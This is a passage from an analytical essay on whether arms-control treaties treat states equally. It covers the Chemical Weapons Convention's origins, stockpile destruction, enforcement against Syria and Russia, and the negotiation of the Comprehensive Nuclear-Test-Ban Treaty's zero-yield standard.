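On 13 May 1991 Bush dropped the condition. His *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (Bush 1991) committed the United States "unconditionally" to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the convention's entry into force. He also renounced their use for any reason, including retaliation, from the day the convention took effect. He said the United States would ask every other state to make both promises.

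He replaced the reserve with a different kind of pressure, a requirement that parties to the convention refuse to trade in materials related to chemical weapons with countries that stayed out. Any country could escape this penalty by joining, so it encouraged wide membership without giving any member a permanent privilege.

Other governments' opposition clearly played some part in the change. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*, Bush's officials admitted that the plan to keep a reserve of chemical weapons had been extremely unpopular in Geneva. Only the Soviet Union, the one other state that admitted having such weapons, had endorsed it.

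Opponents of the treaty also thought the concession was important. *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, complained that the concession had helped put the negotiations "on the fast track". The paper gave equal credit to a softer American position on inspections, so the reserve was probably not the only obstacle.

### How much the superpowers were giving up

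The simplest explanation is that the United States was already getting rid of most of its stockpile. In 1985 Congress ordered the destruction of the older weapons, some of which were deteriorating. By 1989 the deadline was 1997 and the expected cost at least 2.7 billion dollars. The order covered 80 to 90 percent of the stockpile, about the share that Bush offered to destroy in the first stage of his plan. Some observers spoke of "making virtue out of necessity". A Pentagon document, the *Chemical Weapons Demilitarization Concept Plan*, noted that the existing programme "fits well" with Bush's initiatives and could continue with little change.

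However, Congress had also paid for a new generation of binary weapons, which keep two less dangerous ingredients apart until shortly before reaching the target. Production of a binary artillery shell began in December 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*, Secretary of State James Baker argued that if the United States followed the law and also built all the binary weapons it was planning, its stocks would far exceed the 20 percent that Bush had proposed to keep in the first stage. In September 1989 the administration was considering asking for the right to continue production after the convention took effect, but it dropped the idea the following February. The law therefore helps to explain why the United States destroyed its old weapons, but not why it agreed to have no new ones.

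Doubts about the weapons' military value may explain more. Chemical weapons are awkward to store, transport and disperse, and an army needs them in large quantities. Thakur and Haru say that chemical weapons have never decided the outcome of a war. The American binary programme was behind schedule, with technical problems delaying its main bomb. Weapons intended for a war in Europe were also worth much less because seven NATO members, including Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway, had said that they would not accept them on their territory even in a crisis. The United States had also agreed to remove its existing stocks from West Germany.

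The threat that had justified the American stockpile was also fading as relations with Russia changed. Zanders and French (1999), in *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, point out that Russia still had 40,000 tons of chemical agents in the late 1990s, but that few Western planners then saw them as a direct danger.

The superpowers still saw some value in chemical weapons, or they would not have argued for two years over 500 tons. Even after 1991, Heritage Foundation analysts argued that outlaw states would cheat and that the United States should keep chemical munitions as a deterrent. They also wanted it to reserve the right to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons in extraordinary circumstances. This nuclear option suggests one reason why the chemical munitions were unnecessary, since a nuclear-armed state has other ways to deter a gas attack.

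### Proliferation and the Gulf War

The superpowers were also afraid that more countries would acquire chemical weapons. Iraq had used them against Iran, and the United States suspected Libya of building a factory for them. Estimates of how many countries had them, besides the two declared possessors, ran from 10 to 20, although few of the allegations had been independently confirmed. In June 1990 the American and Soviet governments issued a *Joint Statement on Non-Proliferation*, which opposed the spread of chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and missiles.

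This fear made an equal ban attractive to the United States and the Soviet Union, which would be safer in a world with no chemical weapons than in one where they and twenty other countries had them. They might have preferred to be the only two countries with such weapons, but they could not easily arrange that. Many developing countries now had chemical industries that could make weapons, and inspectors needed access to those industries. Zanders and French therefore stress that the convention had to attract states that neither possessed chemical weapons nor felt threatened by them. The promises about trade and technology in Article XI gave these states one reason to join. Equal duties probably gave them another, given how strongly the non-aligned governments had objected to discrimination. Thakur and Haru also credit equality with encouraging more states to join from the start.

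The Gulf War of early 1991 seems to have persuaded Washington to accept the ban. In his statement that May, Bush said the war had shown again that "unscrupulous regimes" would threaten innocent people with chemical weapons as long as the weapons were allowed to exist. Many observers also concluded that conventional firepower was more than adequate against an enemy with poison gas, which left little purpose for an American chemical reserve.

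It is harder to say why Iraq did not use gas in that war. Admiral David Jeremiah, the vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the Iraqis might have stored their chemical weapons deep inside the country and run out of time to distribute them. If he was right, the war did not really test whether conventional forces could deter a chemical attack. It could still affect American policy if officials believed that it had tested this. The timing suggests that the war did affect it, because other governments had opposed the reserve since 1989 without success, and Bush gave it up less than three months after the fighting ended.

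### The stigma on poison

Moral disgust is another possible reason. The political scientist Richard Price argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that low military value cannot by itself explain why states treat gas as unacceptable, because armies have usually come to accept other new weapons that people first condemned as cruel. Thakur and Haru point out that states ran their chemical programmes in secret and took no public pride in them, whereas a nuclear arsenal can bring prestige. A leader who renounces chemical weapons therefore loses little standing and may gain some.

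The stigma did not stop Iraq from gassing Iranians, or the United States from starting a new production line in 1987. It probably worked indirectly, by making the weapons hard to fund and to station abroad. Congress refused for years to fund the binary programme and then funded it only under strict conditions, and several allied governments would not have the finished weapons on their soil. The low military value of chemical weapons was thus partly a result of the stigma, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

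### Equality as a cause

The demand for equal treatment seems to have made a real difference, and the best evidence is the fate of the last 2 percent. The United States had its own reasons to destroy nearly all its old weapons and might well have done so without a treaty. It had less reason to give up a small, cheap reserve, and both superpowers had agreed to keep one. The convention would probably have allowed such reserves if other governments had been willing to sign on those terms.

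But the same governments that gave way over chemical weapons had refused in Paris even to mention their nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because most countries opposed the Arab states over linking the chemical ban to nuclear disarmament, while almost nobody supported the United States over keeping a chemical reserve. Even so, objections from other negotiators in Geneva would probably not have moved the United States if it had considered chemical weapons vital to its defence. Equal obligations probably secured the final step to zero and helped to bring in states that had no stockpiles to give up. They could do so because the strongest states had already lost most of their interest in chemical weapons.

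## Have the convention's equal duties been applied equally?

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying their declared stockpiles on 7 July 2023, when a plant at Blue Grass, Kentucky, destroyed the last munition, an American rocket filled with sarin. According to the OPCW (2023), its inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes since 1997. The declared total had changed slightly over time, and the OPCW (2015) had reported it as 72,524.542 tonnes. Walker (2021), in *In Search of a Chemical Weapons-Free World*, attributes such changes to measurements taken on site during destruction.

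| Possessor | Declared tonnes | Finished | Measured against the deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | July 2007 | About ten weeks after the 2007 deadline |
| South Korea | Not published | July 2008 | Within its extension |
| India | 1,044 | March 2009 | Within its extension |
| Syria | 1,308 | January 2016 | After its own deadline of June 2014 |
| Russia | 40,000 | September 2017 | Five years after the 2012 deadline |
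| Libya | About 1,400 | January 2018 | Nearly six years after the 2012 deadline |
| Iraq | Not known | March 2018 | Joined in 2009, with no fixed deadline |
| United States | 28,600 | July 2023 | Eleven years after the 2012 deadline |

Russia and the United States held 95 percent of all declared chemical weapons. The OPCW refers to South Korea in its reports only as "A State Party" because South Korea asked for confidentiality. Iraq's weapons lay in damaged bunkers that were too dangerous to enter, so nobody could weigh them.

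### Missed deadlines

No possessor met the April 2007 deadline, but each could request one extension of up to five years, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes. Walker writes that every possessor missed deadlines, while India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention says that India finished well before the date the OPCW had set. Both can be right, because India missed the original deadline but met the extended one.

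Libya, Russia and the United States missed the 2012 deadline too. In early 2013 more than 15,000 tonnes, about a fifth of the declared total, had yet to be destroyed. The other parties had expected this. At the end of 2011 the Conference of the States Parties, in which every party has one vote, decided by 101 votes to 1 not to penalise the three. It told them to finish in the shortest time possible, name a completion date and report regularly on progress.

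Iran, whose soldiers and civilians had suffered Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, cast the only vote against. It argued that missing the final deadline was a breach of the convention and that the parties should treat it as one. Iran had its own quarrel with Washington, but its legal argument was strong, because the annex made 2012 the final limit and the conference cannot amend the annex with an ordinary decision.

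Russia had a better excuse than the United States. Walker writes that American officials who visited the Russian stockpile at Shchuch'ye in 1994 found poor security, no plan for destroying the weapons and no money to do it quickly. Russia began destruction only in 2002 and finished fifteen years later, largely thanks to money and technical help from other governments. Because Russia needed this help, the rule that possessors pay for destruction was not strictly applied to it.

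The United States could afford the work and started early, destroying 1,436 tonnes before the convention took effect. But people living near the depots at Pueblo, Colorado, and Blue Grass objected to incinerators, so the government had to develop other methods. The two depots held 2,824 tonnes, about a tenth of the American stockpile. Destruction of this last tenth began at Pueblo in 2015, three years after the final deadline, and at Blue Grass in 2019. Walker says that most parties cared more about protecting workers, residents and the environment than about the dates.

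The convention's parties penalized neither the United States nor Russia for destroying their chemical weapons late. They were equally patient with Libya, which had a far smaller stockpile and went through a civil war, so the leniency was not limited to great powers. All three states were destroying their weapons under inspection, and none claimed a right to keep any. The parties seem to have distinguished between states that were late and states that refused. Still, the United States and Russia benefited most from the lack of any penalty, since they had the most to destroy.

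### American limits on inspection

When the US Senate approved the convention in April 1997, one of its conditions was that no sample collected by inspectors in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. Congress repeated this rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which also lets the president deny any inspection that he decides may threaten the country's national security interests.

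The convention contains neither exception, and its Verification Annex lets inspectors send samples to outside laboratories when they cannot analyse them on site. The convention also bans reservations, so Congress used a statute to claim an exemption that the United States could not have written into its ratification.

Defenders of the act point out that it has had little practical effect. No president is publicly known to have used the power of refusal, and American plants receive routine inspections like those elsewhere. Inspectors can do much of their analysis on site or use an accredited laboratory inside the United States. Under general treaty law, a state cannot use its own laws to justify breaking a treaty, so an American refusal would still be a violation.

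This defence works for routine inspections, but the limits would matter most in a serious dispute. If another government accused the United States of hiding nerve agent, it would be unlikely to accept a clean result based only on analysis by American laboratories. The president could also stop the inspection before it began, and American courts would have no reason to object. Other parties could copy the law, as its American critics warned at the time. A weak state that did so would probably face more suspicion than the United States has. So far, though, the inequality lies in the power the United States has reserved, not in any use of it.

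### Export controls on other members

Article XI bars parties from keeping restrictions on chemical trade among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under the convention, and requires them to bring their national trade rules into line. Some parties say the Australia Group violates this article.

The Australia Group began in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for its poison gas from Western companies. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, agree on lists of chemicals and equipment that exporters may sell only with a government licence. Some of the listed goods are not in the convention's schedules. Iran, Cuba and Pakistan are among the states that have objected that a party in good standing can lose a purchase because of rules it had no vote on. The group's members appeared to concede part of the point in August 1992, when they promised to review their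 controls with the aim of lifting them for parties that fully complied, but the controls remain more than thirty years later.

The members answer that a licence requirement is not a ban, and that they refuse few applications. They also rely on Article I, which forbids every party from helping anyone acquire chemical weapons. A government that sells ingredients without asking what they are for might violate that duty.

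Syria strengthens the case for keeping export controls even on parties to the convention. It joined in 2013 and remained formally in good standing until 2021, but Walker thinks that during those years it either hid part of its stockpile or illegally imported ingredients for new weapons. If exporters had dropped their controls for every party, the Assad government could have bought the ingredients openly.

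But this shows only that suppliers need some way to refuse a suspected cheat, not why they alone should decide who is suspect when the convention has its own inspectorate and council. The group has become more mixed, and India, once a critic, joined in 2018. But existing members must approve new ones, so a country cannot escape the controls simply by obeying the convention. Of the complaints about how the convention operates, this one probably has the most substance for developing countries, because it concerns everyday trade rather than a crisis that may never happen.

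### Seats on the Executive Council

The Executive Council oversees the OPCW's work between the annual conferences, and 16 of its 41 seats normally go to countries with large chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Reserved, as a rule, for large industries |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and other states | 10 | 5 |
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
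| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Alternating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | 0 |

The same countries tend to return to the Executive Council. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* lists Algeria, South Africa, Sudan and Tunisia in all four African groups between 2005 and 2011. China, India, Iran, Japan and Pakistan have likewise held Asian seats throughout recent years. Smaller states in these regions have had to share the remaining seats.

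The case for reserved seats is that inspectors spend much of their time in these countries' factories, so their governments have the most at stake in how inspections work. The reservation also applies within each region, so Africa's largest producers do not compete with Germany. A country can gain a claim to a seat by building a chemical industry. Asian governments still want more seats for their region, according to TASS's *Russia calls on OPCW member states to support its candidacy* (2026).

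Russia's recent defeats suggest that the reservation does not guarantee a seat. Russia almost certainly has the largest chemical industry in the Eastern European group, yet it has lost every election since 2023. That year it won 65 votes, one fewer than it needed. By 2025 its support had fallen to 51 votes, TASS reports. Ukraine won one of the region's seats that year with 99.

Russian diplomats call this an abuse. Vladimir Tarabrin, Russia's representative, complained that countries with shared military interests now hold more than a third of the council, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). Most decisions of substance need 28 of the 41 votes, so 14 members, just over a third, can block them by acting together. His deputy, Azar Dzhioev, said in TASS's *EU, NATO members interfering in OPCW Executive Council elections* (2026) that any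 member could now demand a vote to reject a regional nominee it disliked. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, disagrees, saying that a state which systematically violates the convention "cannot oversee its implementation", according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*.

The charge of discrimination is weak, because Russia had the same right to stand and the same single vote as its rivals. The conference elects the council, and no region is entitled to have its preferred candidates approved. Dzhioev's warning about other regions deserves more attention, because if majorities begin to reject candidates there for political reasons, small states with unpopular governments will have less protection than Russia has.

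### The removal of José Bustani

In April 2002 the United States persuaded a special session of the conference to dismiss José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat who had led the OPCW since it opened in 1997. The parties had unanimously given him a second term, due to end in 2005.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging the organisation and of launching initiatives without consulting its members. Bustani and his supporters believed the real American objection was to his attempt to bring Iraq into the convention. Iraqi membership would have sent OPCW inspectors into the country while the American government was building its case for war. The American complaints about management may also have been sincere, since some other governments shared them and the organisation was short of money.

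The United States first went to the Executive Council, where a motion of no confidence in the OPCW's director-general failed. At the special session, 48 states voted to dismiss him, 7 voted against and 43 abstained. Abstentions did not count, so the votes of about a third of the membership were enough. In 2003 the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from the OPCW, found the dismissal unlawful. It reasoned that international officials could not be independent if member states could remove them without proper grounds or procedure. The Tribunal awarded him lost pay and 50,000 euros in damages, but by then the OPCW had a new director-general.

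Equal voting did little to offset American influence over Bustani's removal. The American government can say in its defence that it won a vote in which it had no more weight than Brazil, but it was also the organisation's largest contributor, and many delegates feared what would happen to the budget if he stayed. The episode is the clearest sign in the convention's history of one state's influence over the people meant to inspect it, although no later director-general has lost the post in this way.

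### Syria's suspension and return

Syria is the only party the others have formally punished. It joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed a reported 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Russia and the United States had pressed it to join, and membership helped it avoid American air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which ships carried out of the country in 2014, but its forces went on using sarin and chlorine.

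In 2018 the parties created a team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its first report, in April 2020, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once in attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council then gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities used for the attacks, and to resolve all open questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of this, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

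In April 2021 the conference suspended some of Syria's rights. Asharq Al-Awsat reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions, with Russia, China and Iran among those opposed. Syria lost the right to vote in the conference and the council, to stand for the council and to hold office in either body. It kept all its duties, and *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition* (Abdulghany, 2026) explains that it could still attend meetings and submit documents. The penalty came four years after the attacks and did not make the Assad government cooperate.

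Access improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets at several sites. Syria's representative put the number at more than 70 and said searchers had also found ingredients for sarin, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy* (2026). The OPCW has information that more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the programme, and its inspectors had visited just over 20 by late May. The Syrian army opened an investigation after 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

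In June 2026 Syria's new government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage sites and munitions. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, including the vote it had lost five years earlier. Qatar proposed the decision and 66 other states co-sponsored it.

But the council did not apply the test that the conference had set in 2021, which required Syria to complete every measure demanded in 2020 before regaining its rights. At the time, 19 of 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open. The parties had made the council's decision possible in November 2025 by letting it decide "taking into account any progress made". Their decision, the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), adds that it creates no precedent.

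Under a strict reading of equality, the suspension would have stayed in place, because a change of government does not release a state from its obligations. But the suspension was meant to make Syria cooperate, and by 2026 it was cooperating. Keeping the suspension would have punished officials who were opening sites, even though others had hidden them. Politics probably helped as well, as the restoration came a day after Washington announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism (AP, 2026). The difficulty is the "no precedent" clause, because another suspended state would have good reason to ask why Syria's progress counted and its own did not.

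In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria for the first time since 2014. The 42 aerial bombs were empty, so this removed a means of delivery but no poison. The OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, reported the result to the annual conference in November (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). According to the Syrian state agency SANA, she also said that a team had found more equipment earlier that month, probably for making or using chemical weapons.

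At the same conference, the Syrian delegation asked for a timetable for ending the exceptional measures it still faces, Arab News reported. Decisions dating from 2013 require Syria, alone among the parties, to accept special inspections and report monthly. These extra duties follow from what its government did, and they can end once inspectors have accounted for the programme. They will also cost the other members money, and Abdulghany cites an estimate of 12.3 million euros in additional needs for 2027.

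### Russia after Novichok and in Ukraine

In 2018 a Novichok nerve agent, a type Soviet scientists had developed, poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. They survived, but a British woman later died. Britain identified two Russian intelligence officers as the attackers. In 2020, years before the poisoning with frog toxin, the same kind of agent nearly killed Alexei Navalny. Russia denied involvement in both Novichok cases.

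The parties added Novichok agents to the convention's schedules and asked Russia to explain why its declarations had never mentioned them. In October 2021, 45 states sent Russia formal questions about Navalny's poisoning. Russia answered with questions of its own, and the conference did not suspend Russia's rights under the convention.

Russian forces have also been accused many times of chemical attacks in Ukraine. Censor.NET's *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* gives a figure of almost 3,000 soldiers affected, but this comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. The OPCW has confirmed toxic chemicals in samples from the front, most recently from the Dnipropetrovsk region according to UA.NEWS's *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. It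 has not named who used them, though Ukraine wants it to.

Russia has been treated differently from Syria, and power explains part of the difference. The team that identified the Syrian air force as a perpetrator has a mandate only for Syria. The 2018 decision that created the team also allowed the OPCW to give expert help to any state trying to identify the perpetrators of an attack on its own territory, but no state has used this route to obtain a formal finding against Russia. Without such a finding, the council has not made the kind of demand of Russia that it made of Syria. The conference was able to act against Syria because Syria failed to meet that demand.

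The cases also differ in their evidence. Syrian aircraft dropped bombs on a town, and investigators could collect fragments and trace the sarin to the government's stocks. Proving who carried a small bottle of poison into an English city requires intelligence that governments are reluctant to share. On a battlefield, soldiers may struggle to preserve samples and to show which side fired a grenade.

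It might be possible to suspend Russia by a vote. The conference can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. If the 46 states that backed Russia for the council in 2026 all opposed suspension, it would need 92 votes to pass. Poland won 117 votes in that election, though it is easier for a government to vote for Poland than to punish Russia openly.

Russia is much better protected in the UN Security Council than in the OPCW. In the gravest cases, Article XII requires the conference to bring the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions, and Russia has a veto there. It used this veto in 2017 to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation into attacks in Syria. The convention gives all its members the same duties, but its strongest enforcement depends on a body in which only some members have a veto.

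### The challenge inspection that nobody has requested

Any party that suspects Russia, Syria or the United States of violating the convention could have asked for a challenge inspection. None has, not even the American government, which has for years accused Russia and Iran of violations.

Any eleven council members can make sure that an inspection goes ahead, so the voting rule is not the obstacle. If Tarabrin has counted correctly, Russia's critics have more than enough votes.

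The timetable is a bigger problem. The host country can delay access to the site itself for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive. That is too short to dismantle a large factory but long enough to remove a few flasks, and a few grams of Novichok are enough for an assassination. If inspectors then found nothing, the accused government would claim that it had been cleared. It might also demand an inspection in return, at a site the accuser would rather keep private. The council can make the accuser pay if it decides that the request was an abuse.

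Governments have also had easier options than a formal challenge inspection. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain asked the OPCW for technical help, and the OPCW's laboratories confirmed the identity of the poison without having to establish where it came from. In Syria, a special decision in 2013 already let inspectors visit sites that other parties named, which made a formal challenge largely unnecessary.

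The right to request a challenge inspection may still deter some cheating, because a government planning a large secret factory cannot be sure that nobody will ask to see it. This effect is hard to measure and probably weakens as years pass without a request. The parties are also not equally able to use the right. A state with satellites and spies can identify a suspect building, while most members would have to guess or rely on intelligence from a friendly state. The first challenge is therefore likely to come from a well-informed state and concern a weaker one.

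## Does a ban on nuclear tests treat all states alike?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions but not nuclear weapons themselves. Under Article I, no party may conduct "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each party must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and may not cause, encourage or take part in one. The article makes no exception for any state or purpose, so even a nuclear blast to dig a canal is banned.

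Under the treaty, a state with nuclear weapons may keep them, make more and run the laboratories that design them. It may even prepare for a test, provided that it stops before the explosion. During the negotiations, Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations and Iran wanted to close the test sites, according to *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The United States, Russia, Britain and France replied that preparations would be hard to define and expensive to monitor. The United States also refused to discuss closing the sites, saying that they were also research laboratories.

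The treaty does not define an explosion, but the negotiators came to share an understanding called "zero yield". Yield is the energy that a nuclear reaction releases, usually expressed as the weight of TNT that would release the same amount. Johnson, in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, cites the chief American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, who told the US Senate in 1999 that the treaty forbids anything that produces any nuclear yield and allows anything that does not. Weapons research then divides as follows:

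- Hydronuclear experiments set off a very small nuclear chain reaction, so they are unlawful.
- Subcritical experiments use conventional explosives to compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, so they are lawful.
- Hydrodynamic experiments, which study how weapon materials behave under explosive shock without a nuclear yield, are lawful.
- Computer simulations of nuclear explosions are lawful.

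A former Chinese delegate said in 2009 that experts from the five nuclear-weapon states had met in Geneva and agreed on this line between hydronuclear and hydrodynamic work. He could not confirm that they had put it in a formal memo.

### The exemptions that the five wanted

When the Conference on Disarmament began negotiating in January 1994, all five nuclear-weapon states wanted some kind of exception. They discussed the size of permitted explosions mostly among themselves. The table lists the limits they reportedly sought and the number of tests each has conducted. The test counts are from the Natural Resources Defense Council, as reproduced in the report *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

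| State | Nuclear tests | Yield it wanted to allow (TNT equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1.8 kilograms |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 715 | 10 tonnes |
| France | 210 | 100 to 300 tonnes |
| United Kingdom | 45 | About 45 kilograms |
| China | 45 | Officially none; perhaps 500 tonnes if the others had a limit |

Apart from Britain, the states that had tested less wanted to allow larger explosions. Britain's test count is misleading because Britain conducted 24 of its 45 tests jointly with the United States and had depended on the American site in Nevada since 1962. The pattern suggests that states with long testing records could learn what they needed from tiny explosions, while states with short records needed larger ones.

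The American figure came from a safety standard under which a warhead is considered safe against accidents if a bullet or a fall has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms. American officials called this a margin for error rather than a threshold. The other governments were unconvinced. The Acronym Institute, Johnson's organisation, reported a general belief that the United States had the technology to extract considerable design information from explosions of that size. China feared that it lacked the technology for such small tests, so it proposed banning any military explosion that released nuclear energy.

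Even if every party had been allowed the same 1.8 kilograms, the limit would have helped the most advanced laboratories and been nearly useless to everyone else. The American plan was more openly unequal, since it relied on a special agreement among the five nuclear-weapon states that they could conduct very small tests. Egypt and Iran also worried that Israel could already do hydronuclear experiments in a laboratory.

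Britain and France also asked for full safety tests, perhaps one every five or ten years. They argued that the United States and Russia had many types of warhead and could retire one that became unreliable, whereas Britain and France had few. India and Pakistan answered that a state should eliminate a weapon if it doubted its safety. The United States proposed letting any party leave easily at a review conference ten years after the treaty took effect. Its allies objected most loudly, and it dropped the idea in January 1995. Britain and France gave up their request for safety tests that April.

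China wanted an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, the engineering blasts that the NPT had promised to share. It proposed reserving them for the nuclear-weapon states, under international control. Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Sergio González Gálvez, objected that the treaty should not contain "asymmetric obligations", since only a few states could carry out such explosions, according to the United Nations' *Test-Ban Shorn of Disarmament Context Will Perpetuate Nuclear Weapon Reliance* (1996). India proposed adding states that had already conducted a peaceful explosion, which would have included India because of its 1974 test.

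### How the limit became zero

In the summer of 1995 the exemptions became politically impossible. China had tested a bomb on 15 May, four days after the parties to the NPT extended it indefinitely. In June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would resume testing in the Pacific, and the American defence secretary confirmed that Washington was considering a yield limit of up to several hundred tons. The Group of 21 non-aligned states replied that no tests should be lawful for any reason, including safety. Shoppers from Germany to Japan boycotted French goods, and American campaigners sent more than 35,000 letters and messages to the White House and the Department of Energy.

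The scientific case for an exemption weakened too. The American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had commissioned a study from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) assessed whether tests at various yields would add significantly to confidence in each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. According to UNIDIR's history, the report, released on 4 August, concluded that explosions below one kiloton would be of only marginal use in keeping the stockpile safe.

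France accepted a complete ban on 10 August, and President Bill Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban" the next day. Britain followed in September. China endorsed the common wording in March 1996 but still wanted the treaty to allow peaceful explosions, and Russia formally accepted the wording in May. In June China instead accepted a clause that lets a future review conference consider peaceful explosions. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and the parties would then have to amend the treaty, which any one of them could block by voting against it, as NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains.

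The zero-yield standard made the test ban more equal by removing an advantage that a low threshold would have given the best-equipped laboratories. Diplomats in Geneva had begun to insist that the ban be "non-discriminatory", meaning without the kind of privileges that the NPT gives the five nuclear-weapon states. Article I met that demand by setting the same duties in the same words for the United States and for Tuvalu, a tiny Pacific state. But cheating is still not equally easy to detect everywhere, because very small explosions are hard to detect. In 2020, according to NTI, the US State Department accused Russia of tests that had produced a nuclear yield, which Russia denied. Further accusations have followed since 2025.

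The nuclear-weapon states also attached conditions to their acceptance. Clinton's six "safeguards" included a well-funded programme to maintain warheads without testing, modern weapons laboratories and a "basic capability" to resume testing. The sixth was a readiness to withdraw if officials could no longer certify a warhead type that American deterrence depended on. Britain and Russia made similar statements. Any party can use the treaty's withdrawal clause, which is like the NPT's, but only a state with nuclear weapons can give ageing warheads as its reason for leaving.

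### India's objection

On 20 June 1996, eight days before the deadline for a text, Ambassador Arundhati Ghose told the Conference on Disarmament that India could not accept the treaty. She said it was "shaped more by the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" than by the needs of disarmament, according to the Conference's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting* (1996). She called it only a "nuclear-weapon-test-explosion-ban treaty" that left those states free to keep refining their weapons in laboratories. Outlook India's *The scope of CTBT* reported that India wanted the word "explosion" removed from the ban so that it would cover subcritical experiments and computer simulation.

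Ghose also complained that the draft contained no timetable for disarmament. India had proposed a ten-year target for eliminating nuclear weapons, but the draft's only references to disarmament were in its preamble, and she called them "woefully inadequate". She pointed out that governments had agreed to eliminate chemical and biological weapons, and she could see no reason for treating nuclear weapons differently except a wish to keep a monopoly.

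India's foreign secretary, Salman Haidar, said in March that without a link to disarmament, the ban would perpetuate reliance on nuclear weapons by countries that had "concluded extensive testing programmes". Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, who had chaired the negotiations in 1994, complained that advanced countries habitually banned a weapon or activity for the rest of the world once they no longer needed it. Iran said that a treaty that allowed simulations and subcritical tests was not comprehensive, according to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996).

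Events during the negotiations supported them. France exploded six more devices before it stopped in January 1996, partly so that its laboratories could simulate explosions and manage without tests. In November 1995 the US Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical experiments in Nevada using weapon-grade plutonium. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan.

But India had its own reasons for wanting to avoid a ban. In late 1995 American intelligence had detected what looked like preparations for a test in Rajasthan. Ghose said that India's neighbours were continuing their weapons programmes and that India would accept no restraint on its capability while other countries refused to disarm. RFE/RL (1996) reported that Ledogar called India's position "insincere" and said its purpose was to preserve the nuclear option. India had also surprised its non-aligned friends by trying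 to make disarmament a condition for the treaty's entry into force. They would probably have supported strong language in the preamble instead. Johnson reads India's demand as preparation for a refusal. India later blocked consensus on the text, and it separately objected to being on the list of states that must ratify.

India's proposals on scope also had practical faults. A draft it submitted in June 1995 would have outlawed a kind of fusion research that India wanted to pursue, while permitting the peaceful explosions it said it opposed. A ban on simulation would be even harder to enforce, since inspectors cannot tell from outside what a computer is calculating. Even if India's motives were selfish, however, the main claim, that the ban favoured states with long testing records, could still be sound.

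### Did the active testers give up the most?

In one answer to India, the Mexican minister González Gálvez argued that most states without nuclear weapons had already promised in other treaties not to test, so the CTBT created new duties only for the nuclear-weapon states and a few others with the necessary technology. He was legally right. Tuvalu's ratification added nothing to what it had already given up under the NPT, whereas the United States agreed to give up a right it had used more than a thousand times.

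It is less clear that the right to test was still worth much. The United States and the Soviet Union had conducted about 85 percent of the five states' tests, and both had stopped before the negotiations began, the Soviet Union in 1990 and the United States in 1992. The JASON finding suggests that the United States lost little in safety by giving up small explosions as well. It does not show that full-scale tests had lost their value, and the Pentagon had fought hard for a 500-ton limit. JASON's scientists had also begun by reviewing in detail the country's past experience in developing and testing modern weapons, which hardly any other country could match.

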